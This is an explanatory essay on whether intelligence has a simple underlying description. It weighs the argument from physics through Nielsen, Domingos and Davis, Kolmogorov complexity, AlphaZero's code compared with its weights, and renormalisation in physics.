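# Does intelligence have a simple underlying description? The argument from the simplicity of physics

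## The question, and the argument from physics

Intelligence in people, animals and machines can be defined as the ability to learn about and reach goals in a wide range of situations. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), psychology and neuroscience have long disagreed about what a full explanation of it would look like. Some expect a handful of principles from which the rest follows, much as the orbits of the planets follow from Newton's law of gravitation, while others expect a long list of separate mechanisms, each suited to its own kind of problem. The argument from physics supports the first view. Its proponents observe that scientists have repeatedly found a few simple rules beneath phenomena that had looked too varied for that, and they infer that intelligence has simple rules beneath it too.

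John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", once expressed the optimistic view by joking that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, take him to mean that a compact theory, comparable to special relativity, could capture the critical aspects of human-level intelligence, and that engineers could then apply it. McCarthy's figures put the engineering at less than a third of the wartime atomic bomb programme. They also include more Faradays than anyone else. Michael Faraday was an experimenter whose findings Maxwell turned into equations, so even this view implies a good deal of laboratory work before anyone writes the theory down.

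Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, did not expect such a theory. In the 1970s and 1980s he developed the "Society of Mind", in which human intelligence results from a large society of simple, very different processes that he called agents. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote, in a passage that Michael Nielsen quotes in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Minsky attributed the power of intelligence to diversity and rejected the idea that a short list of simple parts would be enough. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby held a related view, that the mind is a Swiss army knife of special solutions that fit humans to their particular environment. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an online essay, describes the same split between theories that treat the brain as a collection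 of largely innate, evolved mechanisms and theories that treat it as a single general learning algorithm.

### Algorithms, networks and training

An algorithm is a sequence of instructions exact enough for a computer to carry out. In *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book on machine learning, Pedro Domingos (2015) notes that a cake recipe is not exact enough, because it does not specify how much sugar is in a spoonful. A program is an algorithm written in a language that a computer can run.

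In ordinary programming, a person writes the algorithm for the job. In machine learning, a person writes a learning program and gives it data and an objective, and the learning program produces another algorithm that does the job. Domingos describes this as computers writing their own programs. In his review of the book, *Pedro Domingos's The Master Algorithm*, Jason Collins (2017) prefers to call it a higher level of programming by humans, since people still choose the data, the objective and the general form of the solution.

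An artificial neural network is one such form. It consists of many simple units arranged in layers, loosely modeled on nerve cells. Data enters at the first layer, each unit combines the signals it receives and passes on a number, and the answer comes out at the last layer. The weights are adjustable numbers that set how strongly the units affect one another, and a network with unsuitable weights produces useless output. Training is the search for better weights. The learning program feeds the network examples, scores how far the output falls short, shifts the weights slightly in a direction that improves the score, and repeats this a great many times. Training leaves the layout unchanged, and nobody chooses the final weights by hand.

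### From the planets to the mind

Nielsen makes the argument from physics carefully, using three examples. The first is the motion of objects in the sky. People have known since ancient times, he writes, that the stars move in a regular way, while comets appear without warning and vanish again. In the sixteenth century, only a foolish optimist could have imagined that one simple set of principles explained all these motions. Newton's theory of gravitation explained them and also the tides and the flight of projectiles on Earth, which was more than the optimist had imagined. The second example is the variety of chemical substances, which Mendeleev's periodic table put in order and a few rules from quantum mechanics later explained. The third is the diversity of living things, which arose through evolution by natural selection.

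Astronomers can use the law of gravitation to calculate where a comet will be next year. Natural selection explains how the variety of species came about, but biologists can't derive the anatomy of a beetle from it. An explanation of intelligence like natural selection could be simple and still leave an engineer with an enormous amount of detail to fill in.

Nielsen concludes only that it would be unwise to rule out a simple explanation of intelligence merely because the activity of our brains looks very complicated. He allows that intelligence may instead consist of many fundamentally distinct mechanisms that evolved under different selection pressures, in which case no simple algorithm for it exists. His definition of intelligence is also narrower than the one above. He counts a computer as intelligent only if it matches or exceeds human thinking, and he treats his question as equivalent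 to asking whether a simple algorithm could think along essentially the same lines as a human brain. That sets a higher bar, since a human mind may contain a good deal that a general ability to reach goals doesn't require.

Other people have drawn a bolder conclusion from the same history. Set out in steps, the full argument runs:

1. Several phenomena looked hopelessly varied until someone explained them by a few elegant primitives, that is, the basic quantities and rules from which a theory derives everything else.
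2. Intelligence looks hopelessly varied today.
3. Most phenomena that once looked hopelessly varied have turned out to rest on elegant primitives.
4. Intelligence belongs with those phenomena, and nothing known about it marks it as an exception.
5. Therefore intelligence probably rests on elegant primitives too.

A weak version of the argument stops after the second step, with the conclusion only that apparent complexity is poor evidence against a simple explanation. The strong version uses every step to conclude that intelligence is probably simple, so it also depends on assumptions about how often apparent variety has turned out to have a simple explanation and about what sort of thing intelligence is.

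Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the gap between the versions plain. Write S for "the phenomenon has a simple explanation" and V for "it looks hopelessly varied beforehand". Then

odds of S given V = prior odds of S × P(V given S) / P(V given not-S).

Suppose someone initially gives simplicity a 20 per cent chance, and that complicated things always look varied. If nine in ten simple things also look varied until somebody explains them, seeing variety lowers the estimate only to about 18 per cent. If only half of them do, it falls to 11 per cent. The weak version of the argument is that the fraction on the right is close to one, which cannot raise the estimate above the initial 20 per cent. The strong version is a claim about that initial figure. Defending it would require more than three celebrated successes; it would require a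 count of cases that includes those in which people hoped for a simple theory and never found one.

Strictly, the examples of Newton, Mendeleev and Darwin do not settle the weak version either. They show that simple things sometimes look varied, but not how often. Nielsen says only that one should not rule simplicity out, which requires only that this sometimes happens.

Minsky had pointed to the brain's hundreds of regions with their different architectures. Nielsen replies that these differences may arise from common principles, just as comets and planets move differently under a single gravitational force. The variety therefore doesn't show that the brain is irreducibly complex. This leaves open whether the brain has such principles. Nielsen says that nobody has argued convincingly against them, but he doesn't claim that the evidence for them is decisive.

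Nielsen favours a simple algorithm more strongly than his argument supports. He admits to this "prejudice" and defends it mainly on the grounds that the idea is optimistic. He thinks optimists tend to discover more than pessimists, even pessimists who turn out to be right, because they have the courage to try new things. When an idea is big enough to define a whole research programme and the evidence is weak both ways, he would rather people work on it than scrutinise the evidence. Someone could follow this advice about how to spend effort while thinking the strong version false.

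Nielsen comes close to doing so. He does not believe that anyone will ever find a really short program for artificial intelligence (up to a thousand lines of Python, C or Lisp) or an easily described neural network for it. He still thinks it is worth acting as if one exists, because the search may teach people enough to write a longer program. He ends with a story about the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who sat silent through an unruly debate in the 1980s between believers in AI and sceptics. When asked for his opinion, Schwartz said that some of the developments under discussion might lie "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen approves of this answer because he thinks the key to AI is simple, powerful ideas, and that many of them will be needed. On that view, McCarthy is right about the kind of ideas needed but greatly underestimates how many.

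### A Standard Model of learning

Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, makes a much stronger claim. He told Patel, in *Why the Future of Machine Learning Is a Master Algorithm*, that a single learning algorithm can discover any knowledge from data, including everything humans have acquired through experience and evolution and everything they have yet to find out. In the prologue to his book, he compares this Master Algorithm to the Standard Model in particle physics and the Central Dogma in molecular biology, because it would make sense of what the field already knows and give later work a foundation. The Standard Model is the theory of the known elementary particles and the forces between them, except gravity. The Central Dogma describes how genetic information passes from DNA through RNA to proteins. In 2015 he spoke to National Geographic of the need for "something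 like a grand unified theory of machine learning".

Machine learning has five schools, each with its own general-purpose method. Symbolists run deduction backwards, from facts to the rules that would imply them. Connectionists train neural networks. Evolutionaries breed programs by mutation and selection, Bayesians revise the probabilities of rival hypotheses, and analogizers reason from similar cases. Domingos thinks each method is good for some things and poor for others, and he wants one algorithm that combines the key features of all five.

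The comparison with the Standard Model shows what place such an algorithm would hold in its field, but it is not evidence that one exists. Domingos writes "if it exists" in the prologue, and he told Patel that only trying will settle the matter. He argues that the algorithm exists in the book's second chapter, drawing on physics, neuroscience, evolution, statistics and computer science. Ernest Davis (2015) finds the case incoherent in *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm*, a review for SIAM News. He objects that the arguments rely on different meanings of "data", "single", "universal", "learning" and "algorithm", and so support different conclusions.

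Davis's example of the NP-complete problems also bears on the argument from physics. These are a large family of hard computational problems, any of which a programmer can translate into any other. In a certain sense they are all one problem, and Domingos counts this in favour of a single algorithm for learning. Davis draws the opposite conclusion, because there are probably tens of thousands of different algorithms for these problems, each suited to the details of a particular case. Problems can therefore share an underlying description and still require many different methods. Similarly, all chemical substances obey quantum mechanics, but chemists still need many separate methods to make them.

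Domingos looks for simplicity in the learning program and expects the programs it produces to be complicated. He does not expect everything to be as compact as mechanics. He writes that Newton could make do with three laws of motion and one of gravitation, but that no single person could work out a full model of a cell, an organism or a society. He compares machine learning to farming, with the learning program as the seed, the data as the soil and the finished programs as the crop. He says a learning program of a few hundred lines can easily generate a program of millions of lines.

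Domingos and Nielsen may be counting different things, so this need not contradict Nielsen's doubt about a thousand lines. A learning program of a few hundred lines could meet Domingos's hopes even if the system it produces, which does the thinking, is far longer than Nielsen's limit. It is also unclear from either line count whether the data should count towards the length.

### What depends on the answer

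Salamon and colleagues wrote for forecasters, who need a probability, whereas a researcher can adopt optimism as a working attitude. They define the "intelligibility of intelligence" as high if a few simple principles, like those of physics, yield efficient algorithms for general intelligence, and low if such algorithms can only be a collection of special-case solutions. The algorithms must be efficient because a simple method that would take longer than the age of the universe to run is of little use to anyone building a machine.

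They thought many disputes about the future of AI stem partly from different estimates of how intelligible intelligence is. If it is highly intelligible, human-level AI should arrive through a conceptual breakthrough, and so with little warning. Neuroscientists' understanding of why the brain works would make brain-inspired AI possible before anyone achieves whole brain emulation (copying a brain's workings into software). AI systems beyond the human level would be much better than people at designing improved algorithms, so growth past that level might be rather sudden. People might also understand powerful systems well enough to demonstrate that they are safe.

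If intelligence is a collection of specialized solutions, Salamon and colleagues expected progress to be gradual, as engineers accumulate tricks or borrow them from the brain. Progress would also rely on black boxes, systems that work without anyone knowing how. Such designs would be too complicated for proofs or for control in advance.

They leaned modestly towards intelligibility but called the evidence extremely preliminary. They considered the record of AI research up to 2010 mixed. Some advances had come from general structural ideas, such as Bayesian networks, which represent how the probabilities of many events depend on one another. Others had come from what they considered special-case tricks, such as PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages.

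Their forecasts are most consistent with one another if the simple thing is a theory of how an intelligent system works. If it is only a learning program, of the kind Domingos has in mind, and it succeeds only with vast amounts of data and computation, the breakthrough might attract little notice when it came. Later progress would then track the growth in hardware, which Salamon and colleagues listed as an alternative to the breakthrough. An engineer could also know every line of a short learning program and still be unable to say how the trained network reaches an answer. In that case, the simplicity of the code would help very little in demonstrating that the system is safe.

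## What counts as a simple description, and of what

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero started with the rules of each game and had no human games to learn from. The paper gives enough detail to compare the size of the learning program with the size of what it produced.

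AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any board position, the network produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search then tries out lines of play, 800 of them per move during training, and favours moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. The share of tries that each move ends up with gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is generally a better guide than the network's first guess. When a game ends with result z, the learning program shifts the weights θ so as to reduce the quantity

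(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The squared difference measures the error in the predicted result. The term with the logarithm shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search, and the term with c keeps the weights from growing too large. The next games use the improved network, so the search improves too.

AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, using 44 million games generated by 5,000 of Google's TPU chips. Each move took 800 simulations and 40 milliseconds, so training required about three trillion simulations. After four hours, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

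### Description length

The description length of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it and then stops. The thing has to be in digital form first, as a string of 0s and 1s. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, recount. In symbols,

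K(x) = the smallest l(p) for which program p prints x and halts,

where l(p) is the length of p in bits. Take two strings of 28 digits:

0101010101010101010101010101

1001110100011010111001011000

In the programming language Python, print("01"*14) produces the repeating string and is 14 characters long. The irregular string has no obvious pattern, so its program has to quote it in full, which takes 37 characters. The difference is modest because the strings are short. If both strings grow to a million digits, the program for the repeating one needs only 18 characters, since only the number in it changes. If the other string comes from tossing a coin, its program will almost certainly need about a million bits.

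Nearly all strings are like the irregular one, because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings. Fewer than one in a million strings of a given length have a program more than 20 bits shorter than themselves.

It might seem that everything depends on the choice of Python. Grünwald and Vitányi explain why it doesn't, using the languages Java and LISP. Someone can write a translator in LISP that converts Java programs into LISP. Put the translator in front of the shortest Java program for x, and the result is a LISP program for x. The shortest LISP program therefore exceeds the shortest Java program by at most the length of the translator. The same holds in the other direction, so for any two general-purpose languages

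|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the languages but not on x.

C can be large, so Grünwald and Vitányi regard a statement that one particular object has complexity b as not very meaningful, and the theory deals mainly with how complexity grows as strings get longer. Someone could invent a language with a one-letter command that prints AlphaZero's weights. The inequality would still hold, because any translator from that language would have to contain the weights. For a single brain or network, then, a difference in description length is meaningful only if it is much larger than the length of any reasonable translator.

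No program can compute K for every string. The length of any program that produces x is an upper limit on K(x), but in general nobody can be sure that a shorter one doesn't exist. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) compresses trained networks and uses the size of the compressed file as this upper limit. A network with many weights can have a short description if it carries out a simple pattern, but not if it has memorised random labels.

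### The weights of AlphaZero

AlphaZero's networks have 27.6 million weights, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). At 32 bits each, the weights take up 110 megabytes, or 883 million bits. The learning program is far shorter. GitHub user erenon (2018) posted a copy of an outline of the algorithm, *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*. It has about 250 lines and 11,000 characters, or 88,000 bits, which is one ten-thousandth the length of the weights.

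The outline omits the rules of chess and the layout of the network, and it relies on libraries for the arithmetic. *A Single-Player Alpha Zero Implementation in 250 Lines of Python* implements the core of a working version for single-player games in about 250 lines. Even if everything missing from the outline took a full megabyte, it would be less than a hundredth the size of the weights.

The weights of such a system therefore have a small description length. The code, the rules and a random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) are enough to regenerate them, because the system received no other information.

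In the outline, 5,000 self-play jobs run independently and deliver their games whenever they finish, so the order of the games depends on the timing of the machines. Recording which job finished next takes about 12 bits, so a plain log for 44 million games would take some 540 million bits, more than half the size of the weights. The short description therefore applies only to a version that runs its jobs in a fixed order. That version would produce different weights from those of 2017, but probably much the same chess player. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) repeated its analysis on a second training run and found that chess concepts developed in the network with remarkable consistency.

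A language model has no such short recipe. Its learning program may be short too, but nobody can regenerate the weights from that program without the human-written text it was trained on. A chess network built by Ruoss and colleagues differs from AlphaZero in the same way. They trained its 270 million weights on ten million human games from the website Lichess, using Stockfish to assign a value to every legal move. To rebuild the weights, one would need the games and Stockfish as well as the code. If each of the 530 million positions in the games took just one bit to encode, the games alone would be some six thousand times as long as the outline of AlphaZero.

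Much of what is in a training set never reaches the weights, so adding the whole set to the bill can overcharge the network. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe a way to count only what the network absorbed. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the next piece of data with the help of the network's current predictions, which costs few bits if the network gave that piece a high probability and many if it did not. Both then train on the piece, so their networks stay identical. At the end the receiver has the data and the trained network. Subtracting what the data would have cost under the final network leaves an estimate of the information in the weights:

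Σ [log 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log 1/P_M(Zᵢ)],

where Zᵢ is the piece of data at step i, Pᵢ is the network at that step, and P_M is the finished network. On a graph of error during training, this is the area between the falling curve and its final level. The estimate is rough, and a stricter method of theirs typically gives a figure several times smaller. With AlphaZero, the receiver could generate the games from the rules, and the sender would have no data to send.

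### Short, fast, unified and understandable

The physicist Frank Wilczek regards description length as the exact form of what scientists mean by simplicity. In *Simplicity*, Wilczek (2012) writes that theoretical physicists try to produce "the shortest possible program that outputs the world". He adds that simplicity leads to depth, elegance and beauty. It often does, but a short description can also take a long time to carry out, rest on no single principle, or make sense to no one.

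Speed is the easiest property to separate from length. A program that describes a molecule by printing the positions of its electrons and nuclei from a list is very long and very fast. *Measuring complexity* (2019) points out that a program can also calculate these positions from quantum mechanics, which makes it much shorter but means it runs for a long time. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure called logical depth for the work needed to produce a thing from a short description of it. The logical depth of x is the least time in which x can be produced by a program at most s bits longer than the shortest one. The definition allows the extra s bits because a slightly longer program may be much faster.

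A string of zeros is shallow, since a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program does little more than copy it out. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett gives the second million digits of pi as a candidate for a deep string, because the program that prints them is short but must first compute and discard the first million. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, so their depth is a conjecture. Similarly, AlphaZero's three trillion simulations show that the known short program for producing its weights is slow, but the weights are deep only if every program of about that length is slow.

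The difference in time explains an odd consequence of description length. A deterministic process can increase the description length of its input by at most the length of its own program, plus a constant. By that standard AlphaZero learned next to nothing, though it ended up with openings, tactics and strategy that are not in its rules. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to the assumption of unlimited computation. They consider only programs that run within a time limit and choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. The length of that program, which they call epiplexity, is their measure of the structure in the data. Someone with less computing time than the training took cannot use the code and seed in place of the finished weights.

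Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are eight such combinations, so eight bits specify a rule completely. The researchers trained networks to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the networks soon predicted perfectly. Under rule 30 they made no progress, and under rule 54 they kept improving slowly as they picked up more structure. All three rules are eight bits long, so if a short rule does underlie intelligence, its shortness alone doesn't indicate which of them it will resemble.

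Unity is harder to define. The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell, in a paper also called *Simplicity*, recounts a joke of Richard Feynman's about a universe with a million million unrelated laws. Each law can be written so that some quantity must be zero. If A is the sum of the squares of these quantities, the theory of everything is A = 0. This formula is short, but its description length is not, because a program would have to spell out what A stands for.

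Even a short description may lack unity. Grünwald and Vitányi mention a sequence in which each digit comes from e^2.3 if the previous digit was a 1, and from 1/π if it was a 0. A small program generates it, but no single idea unites it. Conversely, Newton's theory of gravity is simpler than Einstein's in one obvious sense, but Maxwell, in *Simplicity*, considers Einstein's simpler in a more important one. For him, simplicity is the unity of what a theory claims about the world, regardless of how its equations look.

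AlphaZero's code is a better example of a short description than of a unified one. Its formula for choosing which move to explore next contains the numbers 19,652 and 1.25, and its learning rate drops tenfold at three points in training. These settings look like they were found by trial and error. The argument from physics concerns elegant primitives, which even a very short program can lack.

A description that people understand may be neither short nor unified. Stockfish, in the version that lost to AlphaZero, judged positions by a long list of features that experts had worked out by hand, such as the value of each piece, the shelter around the king, trapped pieces and the pattern of the pawns. It also had a book of openings and a table of perfect moves for endings with few pieces. A chess player could read the list item by item and disagree with it. (More recent versions of Stockfish use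 a neural network for this.)

Nobody can read AlphaZero's weights in that way, though they are not completely opaque. McGrath's team fitted simple formulas to the activity inside the network and recovered many concepts that human players use, but usually only in part. The number and value of the pieces dominated the network's judgement early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later. The formulas revealed correlations, so they do not establish whether the network uses a concept when it evaluates a move. McGrath and colleagues describe their results as far from a complete understanding. Missing information was not the obstacle, because they had the learning program, the rules and the weights.

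### Four things that could be simple

People who claim that intelligence is simple may have any of four things in mind: an ideal that defines it, a program that learns, the finished brain or network, or the laws that summarise how well it performs. Each of these has a counterpart in chess.

The ideal is perfect play, in which a position is worth the best result that the player to move can force. A few lines of code could find that result by following every continuation to the end of the game and working backwards, and the same lines would work for shogi with a change of rules. But chess has about 10^47 positions and shogi about 10^71, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). A computer that examined a billion billion positions a second would need more than a hundred billion times the age of the universe to examine every chess position. The ideal of perfect chess is therefore even simpler than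 AlphaZero, but it doesn't help with playing well in the time available. Researchers have proposed similar ideals for learning in general, such as Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that Rathmanner and Hutter defend in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011).

AlphaZero's learning program is short and fairly general. Silver and colleagues used almost the same settings for all three games, including the two that suited the design less well. Besides the rules, they still had to supply a way of laying out the board as a grid of numbers, the typical number of legal moves, and a maximum length for chess and shogi games. The search also needs exact rules to simulate what follows a move. Few situations outside games come with such rules, so a short program for learning board games is weak evidence that an equally short one could learn to reach goals in general.

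The single learning program also produces three separate networks, one for each game. Engineers choose how large a network is, within broad limits. Leela Chess Zero, an open project that builds on AlphaZero, offers networks from about 30 to 380 megabytes. Learning by self-play can also produce something much smaller. Silver and colleagues mention earlier work by Beal and Smith, whose program started from random numbers and learned only what each chess piece is worth, which is little enough to write on a postcard.

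Trained networks also fall well short of the ideal. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament in which AlphaZero had a rating of 2470 with 400 simulations per move and 1777 when it just took its network's preferred move. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports a similar drop and concludes that the network learns a policy good enough for the search to build on, but not the best one. The finished player is therefore the network and the search together. A simple definition of perfect chess would not help describe the errors this player makes.

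Even if a brain learns by a very simple procedure, it might not have a short description. Bennett estimates that at least several per cent of the coding capacity of genomes goes to "frozen accidents", evolutionary choices that could just as well have gone the other way. A lifetime of experience adds more accidents. A program that regenerated a particular brain would have to include all the accidents that affected it, just as a program that regenerated a language model would have to include the text it was trained on.

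The last thing that might have a simple description is performance. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the chance that one player beats another depends, to a good approximation, only on the difference between their ratings, through a single S-shaped curve. Two numbers are therefore enough to forecast a match, though they contain no information about how either side plays. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, and they judged those positions in entirely different ways, yet both can be rated on the same scale. A simple law of performance is thus compatible with almost any mechanism. A simple mechanism also does not guarantee a simple law, since rule 30 takes eight bits to write down and the networks found no regularity in its results.

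If a learning program is short and receives no outside data, the network it produces has a short description, because the program is that description. The network may still be slow to produce or impossible to understand. If the program takes human text or evolutionary history as input, the network may not have a short description.

### Davis's objection to the Master Algorithm

Davis complains that Domingos's key words change meaning from one argument to the next, and the clearest example is the brain. According to Davis's SIAM News review, Domingos cites the uniform structure of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as evidence for a single algorithm. Later in the book, however, Domingos is willing to consider a Master Algorithm that runs a variety of very different algorithms and combines their votes. Davis replies that a uniform cortex is, if anything, evidence against such an algorithm,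 which would fit better with a brain made of very diverse structures.

In the argument about the cortex, "single" means that one learning procedure operates throughout the cortex. An algorithm that counts votes is single only in the sense that somebody put several procedures into one program, much as Feynman put a million million laws into one equation. Domingos hopes for something more unified, but the evidence from the cortex supports his conclusion only if the Master Algorithm is unified in the way the cortex appears to be.

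His argument from NP-complete problems uses "single" in yet another way, since the problems are interchangeable but still call for many different methods. "Universal" is just as ambiguous. It can describe exhaustive search, which plays board games perfectly given unlimited time, or AlphaZero's learning program, which learns three of them in hours. The word "algorithm" covers both, but an argument for something like exhaustive search doesn't support something like AlphaZero.

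Domingos's arguments don't add up, because they are about different things. A reader could accept that the cortex uses one learning procedure, that NP-complete problems are interchangeable and that exhaustive search is universal, and still have no reason to expect a short program that learns everything in a reasonable time. So it wouldn't be enough for Domingos to answer that each argument makes some kind of unity more likely and that several hints are better than one.

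Domingos also suggests that the Master Algorithm could work out the laws of physics from the results of perhaps a few hundred key experiments. Davis thinks it would need at least a hundred times as many. The number matters because the results would count as part of the description, just as human games do for a chess network trained on them. Even if one algorithm could derive every scientific theory from data, Davis sees no reason why the theories should form a unified whole. They might remain separate, like the three networks that AlphaZero's single program produced for chess, shogi and Go.

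## Why the laws of physics are simple

Theories such as Newton's explain an enormous number of observations with a few elegant primitives. If we knew why nature permits such theories, we could check whether the same reasons apply to minds. In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, the physicist Roberts (2021) starts with the most general theory of a system with many interacting parts and counts the parameters someone would have to measure before using it. He then adds restrictions that experiments support, each of which reduces the count.

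### From a million numbers to one

Take 20 small magnets in a ring, each of which can point up or down. An interaction is a tendency of a particular group of magnets to favour some joint arrangements over others, and one number gives its strength. If every group of two or more magnets can have an interaction of its own, the theory needs

2^20 − 20 − 1 = 1,048,555

numbers, because 20 magnets form 2^20 groups, of which 20 contain a single magnet and one contains none.

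A theory like that predicts nothing. The ring has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible arrangements. If each magnet may also have its own preference for up or down, the theory contains 1,048,575 numbers. Listing the probability of every arrangement takes exactly as many, since the last probability follows from the others. The theory is therefore equivalent to that list, and a physicist would have to observe everything the ring can do to fill it in. Roberts connects this with the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern learning averaged over all possible problems.

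A useful theory has far fewer parameters than the number of experiments it covers, a property Roberts calls sparsity. The simplest way to achieve it is to limit how many parts can interact at once. With a limit of k, the number of parameters for a system of N parts grows roughly as N^k instead of 2^N. If the magnets interact only in pairs, 190 parameters remain.

Locality is a stricter condition, under which parts interact only with their neighbours. An experiment on the Moon cannot affect one on Earth until a signal could have travelled between them. The ring has 20 neighbouring pairs, and a d-dimensional grid of N parts has about dN. Roberts adds that distance would be meaningless if remote parts could affect each other as easily as adjacent ones.

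Finally, physicists find that the same laws hold wherever they do the experiment, a property called translation invariance. All 20 neighbouring pairs therefore have the same strength, so one number describes them all.

| Restriction | N parts in a ring | 20 magnets | 1,000 magnets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 2^N | 1,048,555 | about 10^301 |
| Only pairs interact | N(N − 1)/2 | 190 | 499,500 |
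| Only neighbours interact | N | 20 | 1,000 |
| Same strength everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Limiting interactions to pairs removes by far the most numbers, but the count still grows with the size of the system until the interaction strength is the same everywhere. Roberts's real example is quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrically charged matter, in which interactions have a single strength of about 1/137. Anyone who has measured that number, and the mass of the electron where it matters, can predict the results of almost any other experiment with light and electrons.

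Counting a theory's parameters understates the length of its description, because the count leaves out the framework that gives the numbers their meaning. This framework is one formula for the magnets, but it fills a textbook for quantum electrodynamics. The physicist Wigner (1960), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, remarks that even Newton's law of gravitation looks simple only to a mathematician, since it involves a second derivative, the rate at which a rate of change changes. Still, a textbook is short compared with the results of all the experiments it covers, and it gets no longer when somebody performs another one.

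A law can be short without having symmetries such as translation invariance. *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2022) treats symmetries as fallible guides to simplicity and gives the Mandelbrot set as a counterexample, since one short rule produces an endlessly intricate shape that does not repeat from place to place. *Laws of Physics* (2023) adds that a simple law could change with time, as in F = ma/(t + k). A theory of minds could therefore be simple without any symmetry, but Roberts's count would not explain why it was simple.

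The count also doesn't explain why nature meets the restrictions, which Roberts takes from observation. He does mention, as a partial explanation for why only a few parts interact at a time, that large-scale behaviour tends to be insensitive to small-scale detail.

### Why most details don't matter

A drop of ink spreads through still water at a rate that depends on one number, the diffusion constant, even though the ink particles collide with water molecules in complicated ways. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) worked out what happens to all the other information.

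In their model, particles start together at one site on a line. At each step a particle stays put or hops up to three sites to the left or right, and seven numbers set how often each of these happens. The numbers need not add up to one, so particles can also multiply or vanish. The researchers then calculated how much a small change in the seven numbers would alter the positions an observer sees. They used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much data someone would need to distinguish two slightly different settings of the numbers.

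After one step, all seven numbers are equally easy to measure, because the observer can read each one from the share of particles at the corresponding site. After many steps, three combinations of them stand out: the rate R at which particles multiply, their average drift v, and the diffusion constant D. These are the constants in the standard equation for the density ρ of diffusing particles,

∂ρ/∂t = D∇²ρ − v·∇ρ + Rρ.

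The other combinations describe finer features of a single hop, which matter less as the hops add up. The lopsidedness of the total distribution after t independent steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so after 10,000 steps it is a hundredth of what it was after one. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two kinds of particle, one that hops in a triangular pattern and one that hops in a square pattern. They are easy to tell apart after one step, but indistinguishable after many if their hops have the same average and spread. Similarly, the shape of a water molecule cannot be inferred from a measurement of diffusion and is not needed to predict how ink spreads.

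Renormalisation is a method for finding out which details survive. Return to the ring of magnets with a single strength K, and suppose that an observer can see only every second magnet. Averaging over the ten hidden magnets gives a theory of the ten visible ones. It turns out to have the same form as before, with interactions only between neighbours and a new strength K′, where

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

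If K is 1, K′ is about 0.66. Hiding every second magnet again gives 0.35, and the interaction keeps weakening as the view gets coarser. In most systems the averaging also creates new kinds of interaction, so physicists track a set of strengths. Those that shrink with each round make no difference at large scales, and usually only a few do not shrink. Two materials that agree on those few will behave alike at large scales, however different their atoms are, which physicists call universality.

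Machta and colleagues studied a square grid of 64 by 64 magnets, described by 13 parameters, at the critical temperature, above which the grid loses its magnetism. As they observed fewer and more widely spaced magnets, 11 combinations of the parameters mattered less and less, while two remained important. These two are the temperature's distance from its critical value and the external magnetic field. The same large-scale pattern describes how the density of a fluid fluctuates near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, even though a fluid contains no such magnets.

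Liquids differ greatly in their molecules, but at scales much larger than a molecule their flow depends only on viscosity and density. Transtrum and colleagues think this kind of simplification is why people can understand the world at all. If they are right, a complicated thing can have a simple theory even when its parts aren't simple, so the idea appeals to people hoping for a simple theory of minds.

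There is no proof that the method always works. *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) acknowledges that no single scheme shows every possible theory settling into a simple form at large scales. In an objection discussed in *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018), the philosopher Laura Ruetsche argues that such results are reassuring only to the extent that physicists have included the full range of theories. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) points out that the method also needs a theory whose form stays roughly the same from one scale to the next. The ring is an ideal case in this respect.

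Simplification also requires a wide gap between the scale of the parts and the scale of the observations. Neither the hopping particles nor the grid of magnets became simpler to describe while the observer could see every detail. Machta and colleagues note that many other sciences have no such gap, so researchers in them cannot simplify their models in the same systematic way.

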